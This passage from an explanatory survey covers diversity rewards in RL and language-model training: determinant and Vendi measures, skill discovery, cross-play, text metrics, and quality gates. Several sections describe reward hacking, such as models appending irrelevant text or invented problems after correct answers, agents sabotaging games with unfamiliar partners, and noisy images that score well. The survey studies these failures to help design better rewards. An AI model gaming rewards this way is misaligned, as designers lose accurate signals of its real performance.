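This happens because a stretch of the line adds to the distance of every pair it separates. A stretch in the middle separates two points from the other two, so it counts towards four pairs, while a stretch near the end separates one point from three and counts towards three. So the total is largest when the middle gap takes up the whole line and the points sit at the two ends. Leave-one-out credit has the same effect. In the evenly spaced set, each extreme ending earns 2 and each moderate one earns 1.33, so training makes the moderate endings rarer.

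*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a similar example with 16 points in a square. The average distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on each corner, compared with only 0.71 for a regular grid.

A determinant measures diversity as a volume. Each answer is represented by an arrow of length 1, and similar answers point in similar directions. Two arrows span a parallelogram, and three span a slanted box. The determinant of the table of their similarities is the square of that area or volume. For two arrows with similarity s, it is 1 − s², which is 1 if the answers have nothing in common, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0 if they are identical. A duplicate adds no new direction, so it flattens the box to zero volume, however far apart the other answers are.

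To apply this to the line, the designer needs a rule that turns distance into similarity. Chen and colleagues normally use a dot product, which gives any set of points on a line a determinant of zero. They also tested a Gaussian rule, which works better here:

similarity = exp(−d² / 2w²)

where d is the distance and w sets how far apart two answers must be to count as clearly different. Chen and colleagues used w = 1.

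Their reward uses the logarithm of the similarity table's determinant. A single duplicate would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which would outweigh everything else, so they add 1 to each diagonal entry of the table before taking the determinant.

Another measure, the Vendi score, uses entropy. It divides the similarity matrix by the number of answers, finds the eigenvalues λ of the result and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ). The score behaves like a count of distinct answers. Four answers with nothing in common score 4, and four identical ones score 1. The table compares the measures on the two sets of endings.

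| Measure | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed distance | 4 | 3.33 |
| Determinant, w = ⅓ | 0 | 0.18 |
| Determinant with 1 added, w = ⅓ | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Vendi score, w = ⅓ | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Determinant, w = 1 | 0 | 0.000013 |
| Determinant with 1 added, w = 1 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Vendi score, w = 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The bare determinant always gives the clumped set zero. But when w is 1, the version that Chen and colleagues trained on ranks the clumped set higher, and so does the Vendi score. Adding 1 to the diagonal works like background noise, so small differences between neighbouring answers hardly count. Chen and colleagues compare their objective to D-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing the most informative measurements. To fit a straight line, that method places half of the measurements at each end. Embeddings have many more dimensions, so answers can spread in other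 directions and the reversal may be less common in practice. Still, the choice of w can decide which set counts as more diverse.

### Three ways to train a travel adviser

In their city experiment, Chen and colleagues took 100 recommendations, each with a short reason, from a model trained under each of three rules.

| Training rule | Recommendations out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
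| Reward plus average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Reward plus determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

The effective number of cities, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of these counts, was 1.1 for the reward alone, 3.0 for average distance and 4.6 for the determinant. Even with the determinant, the three favourite cities made up 86% of the recommendations.

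Chen and colleagues see the dominance of New Orleans and Asheville as the clumping that average distance encourages. That fits the arithmetic, but both cities are in the American South, so they are not obvious opposites. The embedding covers the whole answer, so the distance may have come from the reasons given for each city. The experiment also reports only one model for each rule, so some of the difference between 3.0 and 4.6 could be chance.

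### Telling skills apart

A set can also count as diverse if an observer can tell its members apart. Roboticists use this idea in unsupervised skill discovery, where a simulated robot learns a collection of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used version:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z at random and shows it to the policy.
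2. The policy controls the robot for the whole episode.
3. A classifier, q, looks at each state s the robot reaches and guesses which skill number the policy received.
4. The policy earns r = log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the chance of drawing that number.
5. Training improves both the classifier's guesses and the policy.

The full objective is

maximise H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z)

where Z is the skill, S the state and A the action. The first two terms together are the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the skill. The last term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can.

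With eight skills, p(z) is 1/8. If the classifier can't tell the skills apart, it gives each a probability of 1/8, and the policy earns 0. If it gives the correct skill a probability of 1/2, the policy earns log 4 ≈ 1.39, and if it gives the correct skill a probability of 1, the policy earns log 8 ≈ 2.08. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022), which builds on the same method, gives the general maximum for N skills as log N. A robot that sprints in eight directions earns no more than one that stands still in eight slightly different poses if the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1 in both cases.

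Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference can make skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They relied on the randomness term to push skills apart, since skills that move randomly must stay far apart to remain distinguishable. They proved that in simple grid worlds, the best solution divides all the states evenly among the skills. Their simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip, and a four-legged one called Ant learned to jump and walk along curves, though never in a straight line.

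Later researchers got less movement from the same idea. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that Ant mostly learned to hold different poses. For both Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the two distinguishability methods they tested left the robot's final state closer to its starting state than random actions did. A still pose is easier to classify than a stumbling run, so training favours it. On a hurdle task, HalfCheetah did worse the longer it had practised its skills with these methods.

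These results are compatible with those of Eysenbach and colleagues, who described individual skills, whereas Park and colleagues measured averages. A few skills can be athletic even if the typical one hardly moves. The two teams also set the strength of the randomness term differently.

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes an even smaller difference. A robot arm could signal its skill by lifting its hand 9 cm or 10 cm at a certain moment and otherwise move the same way. In one trained policy, every skill appeared to turn the robot clockwise. The proposed fix adds noise to the classifier's input, so that skills have to differ by more than the noise. The designer has to choose how much noise to add, and therefore how large a difference matters.

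Noise doesn't make a robot explore once the classifier can tell its skills apart. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) shows two sets of skills in a grid maze that have the same mutual information, although one set explores better. This can happen because two skills that each stay in their own square are as easy to tell apart as two skills that each cover a different half of the maze.

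### Making distance count

Park and colleagues replace the classifier with a reward for moving:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z, with ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Here φ is a learned embedding and z is a direction that represents the skill. The robot earns more reward the further its embedding moves in that direction. The constraint on the right keeps the embedding from moving further than the robot's state does. Without it, the network could turn a one-centimetre twitch into a huge movement of the embedding.

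With this reward, Ant learned to travel far in almost every direction. When Park and colleagues asked for 16 separate skills, it learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

The new reward also had a loophole, because the robot could earn it without learning a second behaviour. Suppose there are two skills, labelled (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the robot runs 10 metres in the same direction whichever label it receives. If the embedding moves by (10, 0), the run earns 10 under the first label and 0 under the second, for an average of 5. Park and colleagues closed the loophole by making the labels average to zero. With (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the run earns 10 under one label and −10 under the other, so a single behaviour earns nothing on average.

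The method also needs a sensible way to measure the distance between states. If the robot sees through a camera, a change in lighting can alter more pixels than a walk across the room. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) therefore measure distance in time, as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. A one-step change in lighting then counts as a small move, however many pixels it alters. They report that METRA was the first method of its kind to discover different ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid using only images.

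Distance in time favours behaviours that take a long time to reach, which suits walking robots. It would be less suitable if the important difference were small, such as whether a hand had turned a key.

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that METRA's success is not a reason to abandon mutual information. It shows that METRA learns its embedding by approximately maximising mutual information, and that METRA's reward for the policy is mutual information plus an exploration term. A simpler method built on this analysis performed about as well as METRA on six tasks. The paper also found the exploration term important, so the main criticism of distinguishability still stands.

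### Partners who fail with strangers

In cooperative games, designers sometimes define diversity as incompatibility. To train an agent that can work with partners it has never met, such as people, they first need a varied set of practice partners. In the cooking game Overcooked, one pair of cooks might always pass plates on the left and another pair on the right. Each pair does well by itself, but a cook from one pair will struggle with a cook from the other.

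*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) distinguishes an agent's score with the partner it trained with (self-play) from its score with agents that trained separately (cross-play). This suggests a reward for varied partners:

reward = self-play score − λ · cross-play score

where λ sets how much incompatibility is worth. If two pairs succeed separately but fail when they swap partners, they presumably have different conventions.

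The agents may instead have learned to recognise unfamiliar partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents that use "handshakes", small signals early in the game that reveal whether the partner is the usual one. In one example, a player sabotages the game if its partner hasn't moved a plate.

Suppose two pairs both pass plates on the left and would score 100 with any partner. With λ = 0.5, each pair earns 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. If each pair learns a handshake and sabotages every game with a stranger, it earns 100 − 0.5 × 0 = 100, the same reward it would earn if the pairs had learned opposite conventions. Sabotage may also be easier to learn than a new way to cook. An agent that practised with these partners would meet only one convention and would often be sabotaged.

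The repair makes each situation equally likely to come from self-play or cross-play, so the agent can't tell which kind of game it is in. Sabotage then hurts the agent's score with its usual partner as much as its score with other partners. In the example, ruining both kinds of game would lose 100 and save only 50. To keep its cross-play score low, the agent has to play in a way that works with its usual partner but clashes with the others.

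Even when agents honestly fail to coordinate, the cause may not be a difference in conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) found that most Overcooked kitchens allow few alternative conventions. Agents failed with new partners largely because those partners led them into situations they had never practised. When the agents trained on a wider range of situations, the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared in one kitchen, and there were no complete failures in two others. A reward for low cross-play could therefore favour agents that have seen too little of the game.

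That may be why training agents in varied kitchens can work better than training them with varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents on randomly generated kitchens, from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts, and reports better cross-play than training with a varied population of partners. Researchers can also test partner variety by pairing agents with partners that other methods produced, since conventions shared only within one training group would not help there. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) ran this test, and in one game its agents often scored higher with those partners than the other methods' own agents did with one another.

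### Scores for text

With language models, researchers usually check for diversity by comparing words. *ReviewAgents* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews, gives two standard scores. Distinct-n is

number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

and Self-BLEU measures how much each text overlaps with the others, so a higher value means less diversity.

Distinct-n depends on length. If a model names ten different trees in one word each, it uses ten different words out of ten, so Distinct-1 is 1. If it instead writes "My favourite tree is the oak" and repeats the sentence for the other nine trees, it uses 15 different words out of 60, and the score falls to 0.25 even though the trees are the same. A model trained on this score could therefore raise it by writing less.

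*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares many such scores and recommends reporting three together: how far a compression program can shrink the texts, how often long sequences of words recur, and Self-BLEU. Repetitive text compresses well, and compression is much faster than comparing every pair of texts. The three scores overlap little, so using them together makes it harder to miss a kind of repetition, though all three measure only wording.

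Chen and colleagues' results show that more varied wording can be far from what a designer wants. In an instruction-following task, they added 0.1 instead of 1 to the diagonal of the similarity table, which strengthens the push for diversity. The resulting model had the highest word-level diversity scores and the lowest quality of the models compared. Distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

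Chen and colleagues also tested a rival method, which rewards unlikely answers, on school mathematics problems. Useful variety should increase the share of problems that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the rival method raised Distinct-4 from 0.32 to 0.86 but lowered that share from 87.9% to 80.4%. Their own method raised Distinct-4 only to 0.42, but increased the share to 91.2%.

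Embeddings compare meaning more directly, but they can miss important differences. An embedding trained on general text may place two solutions to a problem close together because they use nearly the same vocabulary, even if their methods differ. It may also treat irrelevant differences as important. In an arithmetic experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model increased its diversity score by adding random text after correct answers. They acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the embedding and suggest that a better measure would adapt to the task.

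Chen and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the embedding model with two others, so the gains probably didn't come from a quirk of one embedding. But three embeddings trained on similar text could all miss the same differences. The researchers also had a language model judge diversity, and its judgments matched those of human judges on most of the 18 prompts they checked. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

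### What a measure can satisfy

Mironov and Prokhorenkova take the distances as given and ask what a good measure should do with them. They propose three axioms for sets of a fixed size:

- **Monotonicity:** if two members move further apart and no other distance changes, diversity rises.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a duplicate with something new increases diversity.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in distance causes only a tiny change in diversity.

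None of the existing measures examined satisfies all three axioms. Average distance violates uniqueness, because replacing one of the happiest endings in the clumped set with a new one at ½ lowers the summed distance from 4 to 3.5. Counting different answers violates the other two, because it treats a minor rewording and a completely new plot alike.

The determinant satisfies only continuity. It is zero for any set with a duplicate, so adding the new ending at ½ doesn't raise it while the two bleakest endings remain identical. It can also rise when two members become more alike. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's three-item example, the third item has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.7 to the second. Raising the similarity between the first two from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. An arrow that is close to two very different arrows has to lie almost flat between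 them, so the box has little height. When those two move closer together, the third sticks out more. With 1 added to the diagonal, the score falls slightly in this example, as it should. The Vendi score fails in a similar way. In one example, moving a point away from two others lowered it from 1.941 to 1.916.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that the axioms are compatible by constructing two measures that satisfy all three. One takes the largest product of pairwise distances among subsets of each size and adds up these products. On this measure, the clumped endings score 1 and the evenly spaced ones about 1.24. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, but that matters less in training, where groups are small. A group of eight answers has only 247 subsets of two or more, so a computer could check them all.

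Dividing the credit among the answers would still not be simple. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that no measure satisfying the axioms can be written as the sum of two terms, one depending only on a member's distances to the others and one depending only on the rest of the set. An answer's leave-one-out credit therefore depends on the distances among the other answers as well as on its own distance from each of them.

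A diversity measure can satisfy a list of axioms and still give counter-intuitive results. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) found such measures for its four axioms, so it added a fifth.

Under Mironov and Prokhorenkova's axioms, any measure that satisfies uniqueness and continuity has to ignore which members are duplicates, which many designers wouldn't want. A hundred recommendations with 97 for Tokyo and 3 for New York would be as diverse as 50 for each. This makes sense if diversity means covering the possibilities, as they use the word, but such a measure would miss most of the narrowing that researchers have found in language models. The problem is smaller when the measure is used to reward groups of four answers. A model that recommends the two cities equally often will include both in 87.5% of groups, while one that recommends Tokyo 97% of the time will do so in only 11%,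 so the first will usually get a higher reward.

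## Combining variety with quality

Designers usually want answers that are both varied and good, so the reward needs a score for variety and a score for quality. How they combine the two scores determines whether a bad answer can earn a high reward just by being unusual.

### One example under three rules

Suppose a language model is working on a hard mathematics problem, and its designer scores correctness as 0 or 1 and variety from 0 to 1. An honest attempt is correct 20% of the time and has a variety of 0.1, because honest attempts tend to look alike. Strange text is never correct but has a variety of 1. The simplest rule adds the scores:

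reward = correctness + λ · variety

where λ is the weight on variety. With λ = 0.5, the honest attempt earns 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 on average, while strange text earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. Giving up on the problem pays twice as much as trying to solve it.

A quality gate prevents this by paying for variety only when the answer is correct:

reward = correctness · (1 + λ · variety)

The honest attempt now earns 0.2 × 1.05 = 0.21, and strange text earns nothing. But the model can also add random text after the honest attempt. The answer is still correct 20% of the time and the variety rises to 1, so the average reward rises to 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30.

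A designer can also simply multiply the two scores, without any weight. The table gives the average reward under each rule.

| What the model writes | Adding | Quality gate | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Strange text | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt, then random text | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The attempt followed by random text gets the highest reward under every rule. A gate stops the model from replacing its answer with random text, but the model can still add random text after the answer.

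Lowering the weight λ reduces the risk of adding the rewards but doesn't eliminate it. The plain attempt has a higher expected reward than strange text only if its chance of being correct is more than 0.9λ, which is 45% when λ is 0.5 and 9% when λ is 0.1. On the hardest problems, where the designer most wants the model to try new approaches, it still gets more reward by writing strange text than by trying to solve the problem.

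### Random text after a correct answer

Chen and colleagues saw a model learn to add random text in this way when they trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the additive rule, with their determinant score rewarding variety and an automatic checker rewarding correctness. The model learned to add the irrelevant text after solving the problem. In the published example, it works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, marks this as its answer, and continues with a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

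The checker graded only the marked answer, while the embedding used to measure variety covered the whole response, so the model could earn each reward with a different part of the text. It had little incentive to stop solving the problems, because models trained on this task typically solve about three-quarters of them in one attempt.

Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the variety score by the similarity between the embeddings of the problem and the response, so that irrelevant text would earn less reward. The model then added text that was superficially related to the problem. For example, after calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, it made up a new problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog and solved that as well. (It marked an answer to each problem, so the checker presumably read only the first.) Requiring the text to be related to the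 problem hardly limits how much responses can differ, since the model can make up a different problem about Bobby each time.

The problem went away when Chen and colleagues replaced the checker with a reward model that reads the whole response. Random text then lowers the quality score, so the model can't add variety in a part of the response that isn't scored. They give one example of each failure but no counts, so it's unclear how common the added text was. They acknowledge that needing a reward model limits their method, because many designers train models on mathematics with only a checker.

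When rewards for variety and quality are added together, variety can outweigh quality even if a reward model scores the quality. In one of the GSM8K runs that pushed hardest for variety, the model solved 63.5% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 76.8% after ordinary GRPO. But it solved more problems at least once in ten attempts (91.3% against 87.9%), so whether this counts as a failure depends on how many attempts the user will make.

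Chen and colleagues describe their rule geometrically. Each answer is an arrow, and better answers have longer arrows, which add more volume. But even a worthless answer's arrow has some length. If α (their weight on variety) and β are both 1, the arrow of an answer with a reward of 1 is only about 1.65 times as long as that of an equally probable answer with a reward of 0. A worthless answer whose arrow points in a new direction can therefore add more volume than a good answer whose arrow points in a familiar one.

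### A small bonus for correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, combined a quality gate with a cap. Their method, DIVER, uses GRPO with eight answers to each mathematics problem and an automatic checker. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 + λ · min(d, 0.65)

where d is its variety. The weight λ is 0.1 and gradually shrinks during training, so variety adds at most 6.5% to the reward for a correct answer. (The bonus for surprising a frozen copy of the model had a similar gate and limit.)

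DIVER measures variety in two ways. The first is how little an answer's wording overlaps, on average, with that of the other seven answers. The second is the share of the answer's formulas that appear in none of the other seven answers. A program compares the formulas as strings of symbols, so "x + y = 5" and "y + x = 5" count as different.

Hu and colleagues tested the gate by paying the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones. In both cases, the answers became extremely long and accuracy on the tests fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy was still poor, so added length was only one of the ways the model could earn the bonus without solving the problem.

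With the gate, a model trained on both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 40.7% for similar training without the bonus. When each model had 32 attempts at a problem, the averages were 70.5% and 67.6%. Hu and colleagues also gave the models 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition. The DIVER model solved 26, the model without the bonus solved 23, and the starting model solved 24. Another baseline, which has no variety term and rewards a group of answers if at least one is correct, also solved 24. The differences are small but mostly favor DIVER, including on four other base models.

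It is less clear that the gains came from greater variety. The DIVER model's answers were less varied in wording than those of the model without the bonus (0.70 versus 0.81), and also less varied in formulas and meaning. One reason may be the cap, since answers earn no extra reward for variety above 0.65. Another may be that these scores include wrong answers, which can be wrong in many ways.

The small weight also protects less than it seems to. This version of GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. Suppose all eight answers are correct, seven have a variety of 0.1 and receive a reward of 1.01, and one reaches the cap and receives 1.065. The varied answer then has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38, the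 same as if the varied answer were the only correct one. Changing λ makes no difference here because the division cancels it out.

If four of the eight answers are wrong instead, the varied answer's advantage is only about 11% larger than that of the other correct answers. The pressure for variety is therefore strongest on problems the model already solves every time.

The checker looks only at the final answer, so the model could still add irrelevant text to a correct solution. Hu and colleagues don't report this happening. They had another language model rank the solutions for completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, and it put DIVER's first, counting ties, 76.4% of the time, so irrelevant text was probably uncommon. It would have added little reward anyway, since many answers were already above the cap for wording.

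### Multiplying quality by variety

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, a method that multiplies an answer's quality score by its variety score, after rescaling variety to between 0 and 1. The paper argues against adding the two scores because they can have different scales. If quality ranges over twenty points and variety over one, a simple sum mostly reflects quality, and the designer has to find a weight that corrects for this.

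Multiplying quality by variety removes the need to choose a weight, but it fixes the trade-off between them, because doubling an answer's variety always makes up for halving its quality. An unusual answer with a quality of 0.5 and a variety of 0.6 earns 0.30, more than the 0.27 earned by a much better answer with a quality of 0.9 and a variety of 0.3. A correct answer with no variety earns 0, the same as a wrong one, whereas under DIVER's rule a correct answer always earns at least 1.

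Multiplication also causes problems when quality is negative. If two bad answers both have a quality of −1 and their varieties are 0.2 and 0.8, their rewards are −0.2 and −0.8, so the more ordinary answer gets the higher reward. That may be harmless, but the designer meant to reward variety.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, avoid this by applying the multiplication only to answers that are better than average. They train text-to-image models, generating 24 images for each prompt. A separate network turns each image into an embedding, and the image's variety is the distance from its embedding to the nearest other one in the group. They multiply an image's advantage by this distance only if the advantage is positive, so being unusual doesn't raise a bad image's advantage.

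Measuring variety by distance to the nearest neighbour also avoids the clumping that average distance encourages. In the example of four story endings on a line, each ending would have a variety of 0 if two sat at each extreme, and ⅓ if all four were evenly spaced.

He and colleagues tested the rule on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Adding the variety rule to the rest of their method raised the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original model's 21.84, while the GenEval score stayed at 0.95. On a second task, writing legible text in images, diversity rose from 19.89 to 21.60 and accuracy from 0.91 to 0.92. The diversity score is the average distance between embeddings, apparently from the same network that supplied the reward. If that network's distances are too large or too small for some kinds of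 difference, the test wouldn't reveal the error.

Under this rule, the scale of the diversity scores also affects how much the model learns from good images. If the scores are percentages, a typical distance between two images is about 20%, and the distance to the nearest one is smaller still. Multiplying by 20% cuts the advantage of a good image to a fifth, while a bad image keeps its full negative advantage, so the model learns mainly by avoiding bad images rather than by imitating good ones. Dividing the distances by their average would restore the balance.

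He and colleagues also recommend not dividing by the standard deviation. When the images in a group earn nearly the same reward, dividing turns tiny and often meaningless differences into large advantages. They found that removing this step reduced reward hacking but did not solve the problem by itself. The same change would keep DIVER's bonus small when all eight answers are correct.

### Bonuses that cancel out

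Exploration bonuses have a different purpose, because the designer wants variety only as a way of finding the task reward. The ideal bonus would change how the learner searches without changing which policy is best. Potential-based shaping can do this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the learner for changes in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the usual discount on later rewards. Suppose a route through a maze passes through states with potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and, at the exit, 0. With γ = 1, the payments are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.7, which add up to zero. The learner gets encouragement on the way and pays it all back at the end.

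Over an episode of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because everything in between cancels. The learner can't change its first state, so the bonus can affect the choice of policy only through the last one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the condition that the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end, including when time runs out. If it is, the best policy stays the best, and the ranking of all the other policies stays the same too.

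Novelty bonuses depend on what the learner has already done, so they need some adjustment to fit this form. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to such bonuses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the conversion subtracts all the bonuses the learner has collected at the last step of an episode. A robot that earned 3 points for exploring a building would lose them at the end (with an adjustment for discounting), so it would have no reason to keep wandering once it knew how to do its task. The conversion works only if a bonus doesn't depend on the learner's future actions.

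Hu and colleagues claim the same guarantee for DIVER, which uses the variety of the text written so far as the potential. They offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But in their own derivation, the bonuses add up to γᵀ times the variety of the finished answer, so the final potential isn't zero and the guarantee doesn't hold. For example, two correct answers with varieties of 0.1 and 0.6 are equally good without the bonus, but only the more varied one is optimal with it.

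Meeting the condition would have made the bonus useless. Hu and colleagues set the potential of the question to zero, so if the last potential were also zero, the bonuses within each answer would sum to zero. GRPO gives each answer a single reward, so training would have been the same without the bonus. More generally, a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can't help a designer who finds that policy repetitive.

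DIVER's gate and cap provide a weaker guarantee. Before GRPO's division, a correct answer receives a reward between 1 and 1.065, so the policy with the highest average reward is at most about 6% less accurate, in relative terms, than the most accurate policy. With a weight of 0.5 and no cap, that policy could be a third less accurate.

Even where the full guarantee holds, it covers only which policy is best, and the learner still has to find that policy. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the best possible potential, the true value of each square. The learner learned quickly when its estimates of the value of every action started at 0 or 0.01, but failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the last has a similar effect to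 choosing better starting estimates. This can backfire when episodes are short, by drawing the learner towards any ending, good or bad, or away from all of them.

### Fading the bonus

A simpler way to remove an exploration bonus is to reduce its weight during training. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) mentions a method that lowers the weight step by step to zero, so the learner trains on the task reward alone at the end. DIVER also shrinks its weight, but GRPO's division cancels this reduction whenever all the answers in a group are correct.

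A fixed timetable may remove the bonus before the learner has found the task reward, or long after the bonus has started to interfere with the task. A designer could instead use a constraint to set the bonus's weight. For example, the program could train a second policy without the bonus, and lower the weight whenever the first policy does worse on the task. The bonus stays while neither policy has earned any task reward, which is when the learner needs it. The drawback is the extra computation of training two policies.

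With language models, the constraint might be a minimum average accuracy, but a model can meet that minimum while failing some problems completely. Suppose the model can solve an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, an average of 55%, and the designer requires 45%. If the model solves the easy problem as before and writes strange text for the hard one, its average accuracy is exactly 45% and its average variety rises from 0.1 to 0.55. To prevent this, the designer has to set a minimum for each problem or each answer, which amounts to a quality gate.

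Fading out the bonus also makes less sense when the designer wants the variety to last. If a reward model scores Lisbon slightly higher than Kyoto, further training without the bonus will bring back the repetition. A checker that gives every correct answer the same score does not create this pressure toward repetition.

### When the quality score is wrong

A gate lets through any answer that gets a high enough quality score, including poor answers that the score overrates. He and colleagues give an example from training a model to write legible text in images, where the reward came from a program that reads text. After ordinary GRPO with no penalty for drifting from the original model, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93. But the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds, and their score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. If a designer had added a variety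 bonus for images with legible text, the model could have earned it by varying the noise from image to image.

GARDO looks for such cases by comparing the main score with two others, one for aesthetic quality and one for human preference. Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch on legibility, the main score, but only 20% and 30% on the other two. The 70-point gap between 95% and the other scores' average of 25% suggests that the main score is misleading. GARDO applies the drift penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of them. It also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't hold back real improvement.

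After the same amount of training as ordinary GRPO, the full GARDO method reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75. A small drift penalty on every image gave a similar HPSv3 score (9.89) but lower accuracy (0.86). GARDO preserved quality less well on GenEval, where HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27, but ordinary GRPO reduced it to 6.73.

This kind of check works only if the other scores don't have the same flaw. He et al. name the dependence on extra reward models as their method's main limitation. Updating the reference model adds another risk, because if the policy has already learned to exploit the score, the penalty will start to keep it doing so.

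A reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to its training examples, as He and colleagues point out. A variety bonus favours unusual outputs, which are less likely to resemble those examples, so it steers the model being trained towards the outputs that the reward model is most likely to misjudge. A checker can confirm the final answer to a mathematics problem however unusual the solution is, but it doesn't check the rest of the text. Requiring both a correct final answer and a good score from a reward model would close the loophole that Chen and colleagues found, unless the added text also led the reward model to give too high a score. They don't report trying the two together.

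## Rewarding the purpose that variety serves

If a designer wants varied answers only because variety helps a model solve problems, the designer can reward solved problems and not reward variety directly. This works only if giving varied answers is the best way for the model to get a high reward. The usual reward doesn't meet this condition, because it scores each answer separately.

### At least one success

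Suppose a model can use two methods for a certain kind of problem. Exactly one method works on each problem, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the model can't predict which. With a single attempt, it succeeds half the time whichever method it uses.

Suppose the model now gets two attempts and a reward if either one works. If it always uses the same method, it still succeeds only half the time, because the second attempt fails whenever the first does. If it tries one method and then the other, it always succeeds. The designer doesn't have to define variety, because the reward depends only on solving the problem. Strange text doesn't solve the problem, so it gets no reward.

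The model is guaranteed to try both methods only if its first attempt is in context when it makes the second. GRPO samples each answer independently, so the best the model can do is choose each method with 50% probability. Half the time the two attempts use different methods, and one must work. Otherwise they use the same method, which works half the time, so the overall success rate is 75%. Choosing one method 90% of the time would lower it to 59%.

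Researchers call this objective pass@k. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For rewards that aren't simply right or wrong, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected score of the best answer among k.

### Training for several attempts

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) turns pass@k into a training reward. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer earns credit for how much it raises the best score across all subsets of k answers that contain it. This is leave-one-out credit again, applied to success instead of diversity.

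With four answers and k = 2, there are six pairs. If only one answer is correct, it is the only correct answer in all three of its pairs, so it gets a credit of 3/6 = 0.5. If two are correct, each is the only correct answer in the two pairs it forms with a wrong answer, so each gets 0.33. With three correct answers, each gets 0.17, and with four, each gets zero.

Walder and Karkhanis compared this method, with k = 8, to ordinary training on single attempts. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems solved, averaged over three runs. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples, and they used an easy subset of it.

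| Model and task | One attempt: ordinary training | One attempt: k = 8 | Sixteen attempts: ordinary training | Sixteen attempts: k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
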